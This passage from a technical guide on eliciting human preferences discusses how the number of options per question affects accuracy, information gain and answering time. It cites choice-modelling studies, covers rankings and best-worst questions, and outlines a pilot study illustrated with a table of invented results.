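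Conlon, Dellaert and van Soest (2001), in *Complexity and Accuracy in Consumer Choice*, corrected accuracy for lucky guesses. If p is the probability of choosing the best of K options, their measure is

$$\frac{p - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}.$$

The measure is 0 for random choices and 1 for perfect ones. They tested sets of three, four, five and seven products with three or seven attributes each, and found no significant effect of this complexity. A constant value of 0.8 exactly describes the person who answers at random one time in five. Their result therefore favours the middle column of the table above over the softmax column, although they could have missed a small effect.

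Accuracy did depend on how hard the trade-offs were. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024) builds a theory on the same idea, that options are easier to compare when they have similar features or when one comes close to being better in every respect. The softmax model misses this because its predictions depend only on the total difference in reward. If that difference is the same, it predicts the same accuracy whether one car is slightly safer than another and otherwise identical, or much safer but much slower.

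This is a problem for methods that choose informative questions. D-optimal design favours options that differ a lot in their features but are close in total reward, which people find hardest to compare. Hard questions can still be worth asking. Pinnell and Englert cite an analysis in which questions with closely matched options gave the same precision with 30% fewer respondents and took only 7% longer. But a system that uses the same β for every question will overestimate how much it learns from the hardest ones.

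### Lower ranks and best-worst questions

A ranking gives much more information than a best pick only if people judge the lower places carefully. Hausman and Ruud (1987), in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data*, studied rankings of eight options and found that the estimated weights shrank towards zero as they included more of the lower places, as happens when later picks are noisier. They corrected for this by letting the noise differ between places, which amounts to using a separate β for each pick.

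When options are nearly equal, the information in a pick is proportional to β². If β stays constant, ranking four options gives as much information as 3.8 pairwise comparisons. If β is 30% lower for the second pick than for the first, and 50% lower for the third than for the first, the ranking gives only as much as 2.4 comparisons. This is still more than the 1.5 from picking just the best of the four.

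Pinnell and Englert advise against asking for second choices. They cite earlier surveys in which asking for them added about 15% to the time, and the answers were noisier than first choices and differed from them systematically. The noise alone isn't a good reason to leave second choices out, because in the example above the second pick adds 44% to the information in the first. The systematic difference is more serious, because collecting more answers doesn't remove it.

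Some of the apparent noise in rankings may come from the model rather than the people. *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification* (Yan and Yoo, 2014) considers people who form one noisy impression of each of three options and rank them accordingly, taking equal care over every place. The errors are Gaussian or uniform, but the analyst fits a Plackett-Luce model, which assumes Gumbel errors. Fitting full rankings instead of best picks shrinks one estimated reward by 15% to 17% and the other by 27% to 31%, so an analyst would wrongly conclude that people were careless about the lower places. Having people repeat some rankings is a better check, because it directly shows how often they change the order of their lower picks.

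Best-worst questions, which Finn and Louviere introduced in 1992, ask only for the best and worst options, on the idea that people find extremes easier to identify. With four nearly equal options, naming the best and the worst is worth 2.8 pairs under a softmax model of both picks, compared with 3.8 for a full ranking. The only comparison left out is between the two middle options, which is often the least reliable. With six options, the figures are 3.3 and 7.1, so the best-worst format loses much more. It also requires assuming that people reject options for the same reasons they choose them. A designer can check this by fitting the best and worst picks separately and comparing the weights.

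### A stopping rule that includes the size of the question

Bıyık and colleagues proposed choosing the query with the highest information gain minus cost, and stopping when even that query's value is negative. This rule can also take account of K, the number of options, because the cost can reflect how long a query takes or how hard it is to interpret, though it can also be the same for every query. In one experiment, they gave a lower cost to pairs that differed mainly in one feature, which avoids difficult trade-offs. They set the cost using 100 simulated people, aiming to stop when learning levelled off, and tested it on 100 others. The rule stopped close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest. All the queries in these tests were pairs.

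To apply the rule to K, a designer can subtract a fixed number of bits from the information gain for each second of expected answering time. Based on the consumers' times in the survey above, a question with K options takes about 6 + 1.5K seconds. If the designer subtracts 0.05 bits per second and the person is 90% accurate for any K, a question with seven options has a net value of 2.08 − 0.83 = 1.25 bits, and one with 16 options has a net value of 3.14 − 1.50 = 1.64 bits.

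The rule therefore selects 16 options, which is a mistake if there is time for more questions. In five minutes, a person can answer ten questions with 16 options, for 31 bits, or 18 questions with seven options, for 37 bits (if later questions are as informative as the first). The rule subtracts a time penalty from each question's information gain separately, so it doesn't account for what else the person could do with the time. It's better to choose K by bits per minute and use the time penalty only to decide when to stop asking questions.

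The best number of options per question falls as the system learns. Once the remaining options are nearly equal, picking the best of three gives as much information as 1.33 pairwise questions, and picking the best of four gives as much as 1.5. With these answering times, the number of options that gives the most bits per minute drops from seven at the start to three at this point.

The stopping test should cover questions of every available size. Suppose that a question is worth asking only if it yields more than 0.012 bits per second. Late in learning, a pair that takes 9 seconds might yield 0.100 bits, which is less than the 0.108 required, so a system that can only ask about pairs would stop. A question with three options that takes 10.5 seconds and yields 0.133 bits would still be worth asking, because it needs only 0.126.

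### A short pilot

Answering times and errors depend on the material, so a designer should measure both before choosing K.

1. Choose a few sizes, such as two, four and six, and assign people to them at random. If each person sees several sizes, vary the order, since habits from one size can carry over to the next.
2. Give everyone some practice questions. Pinnell and Englert found that answering times halved after about three questions. Then record the median time for each size, including the time to read the prompt.
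3. Repeat some queries later in the session, with the options in a new order. Keep inconsistent people in the data, or remove them with a separate attention check that is equally strict for every size.
4. Estimate the noise separately for each K. If a share a of repeated best picks agree and errors fall evenly, accuracy is

$$p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{(K-1)(aK-1)}}{K}.$$

5. Calculate the information gain at that accuracy, divide it by the median time, and compare the sizes.

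Here is an example with invented results:

| Options | Median time (seconds) | Repeated picks that agree | Estimated accuracy | Bits per question | Bits per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 82% | 90% | 0.53 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 12 | 58% | 75% | 0.79 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 15 | 39% | 60% | 0.69 | 2.7 |

Four options come out ahead in this pilot. With 100 repeated queries, the standard error of the figure for four options is about 15%, so the pilot could rule out six options but couldn't separate four from two. Fitting β to all the answers, with the same reward weights for every size, makes better use of the data than comparing agreement rates. Those rates are still a useful check on the fit, although people who remember their first answer will look more accurate than they are. For rankings, the designer should instead fit a separate β for each place and calculate the information gain from the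 Plackett-Luce model. If two sizes are still close, the smaller one is safer because people are less likely to give up partway through.
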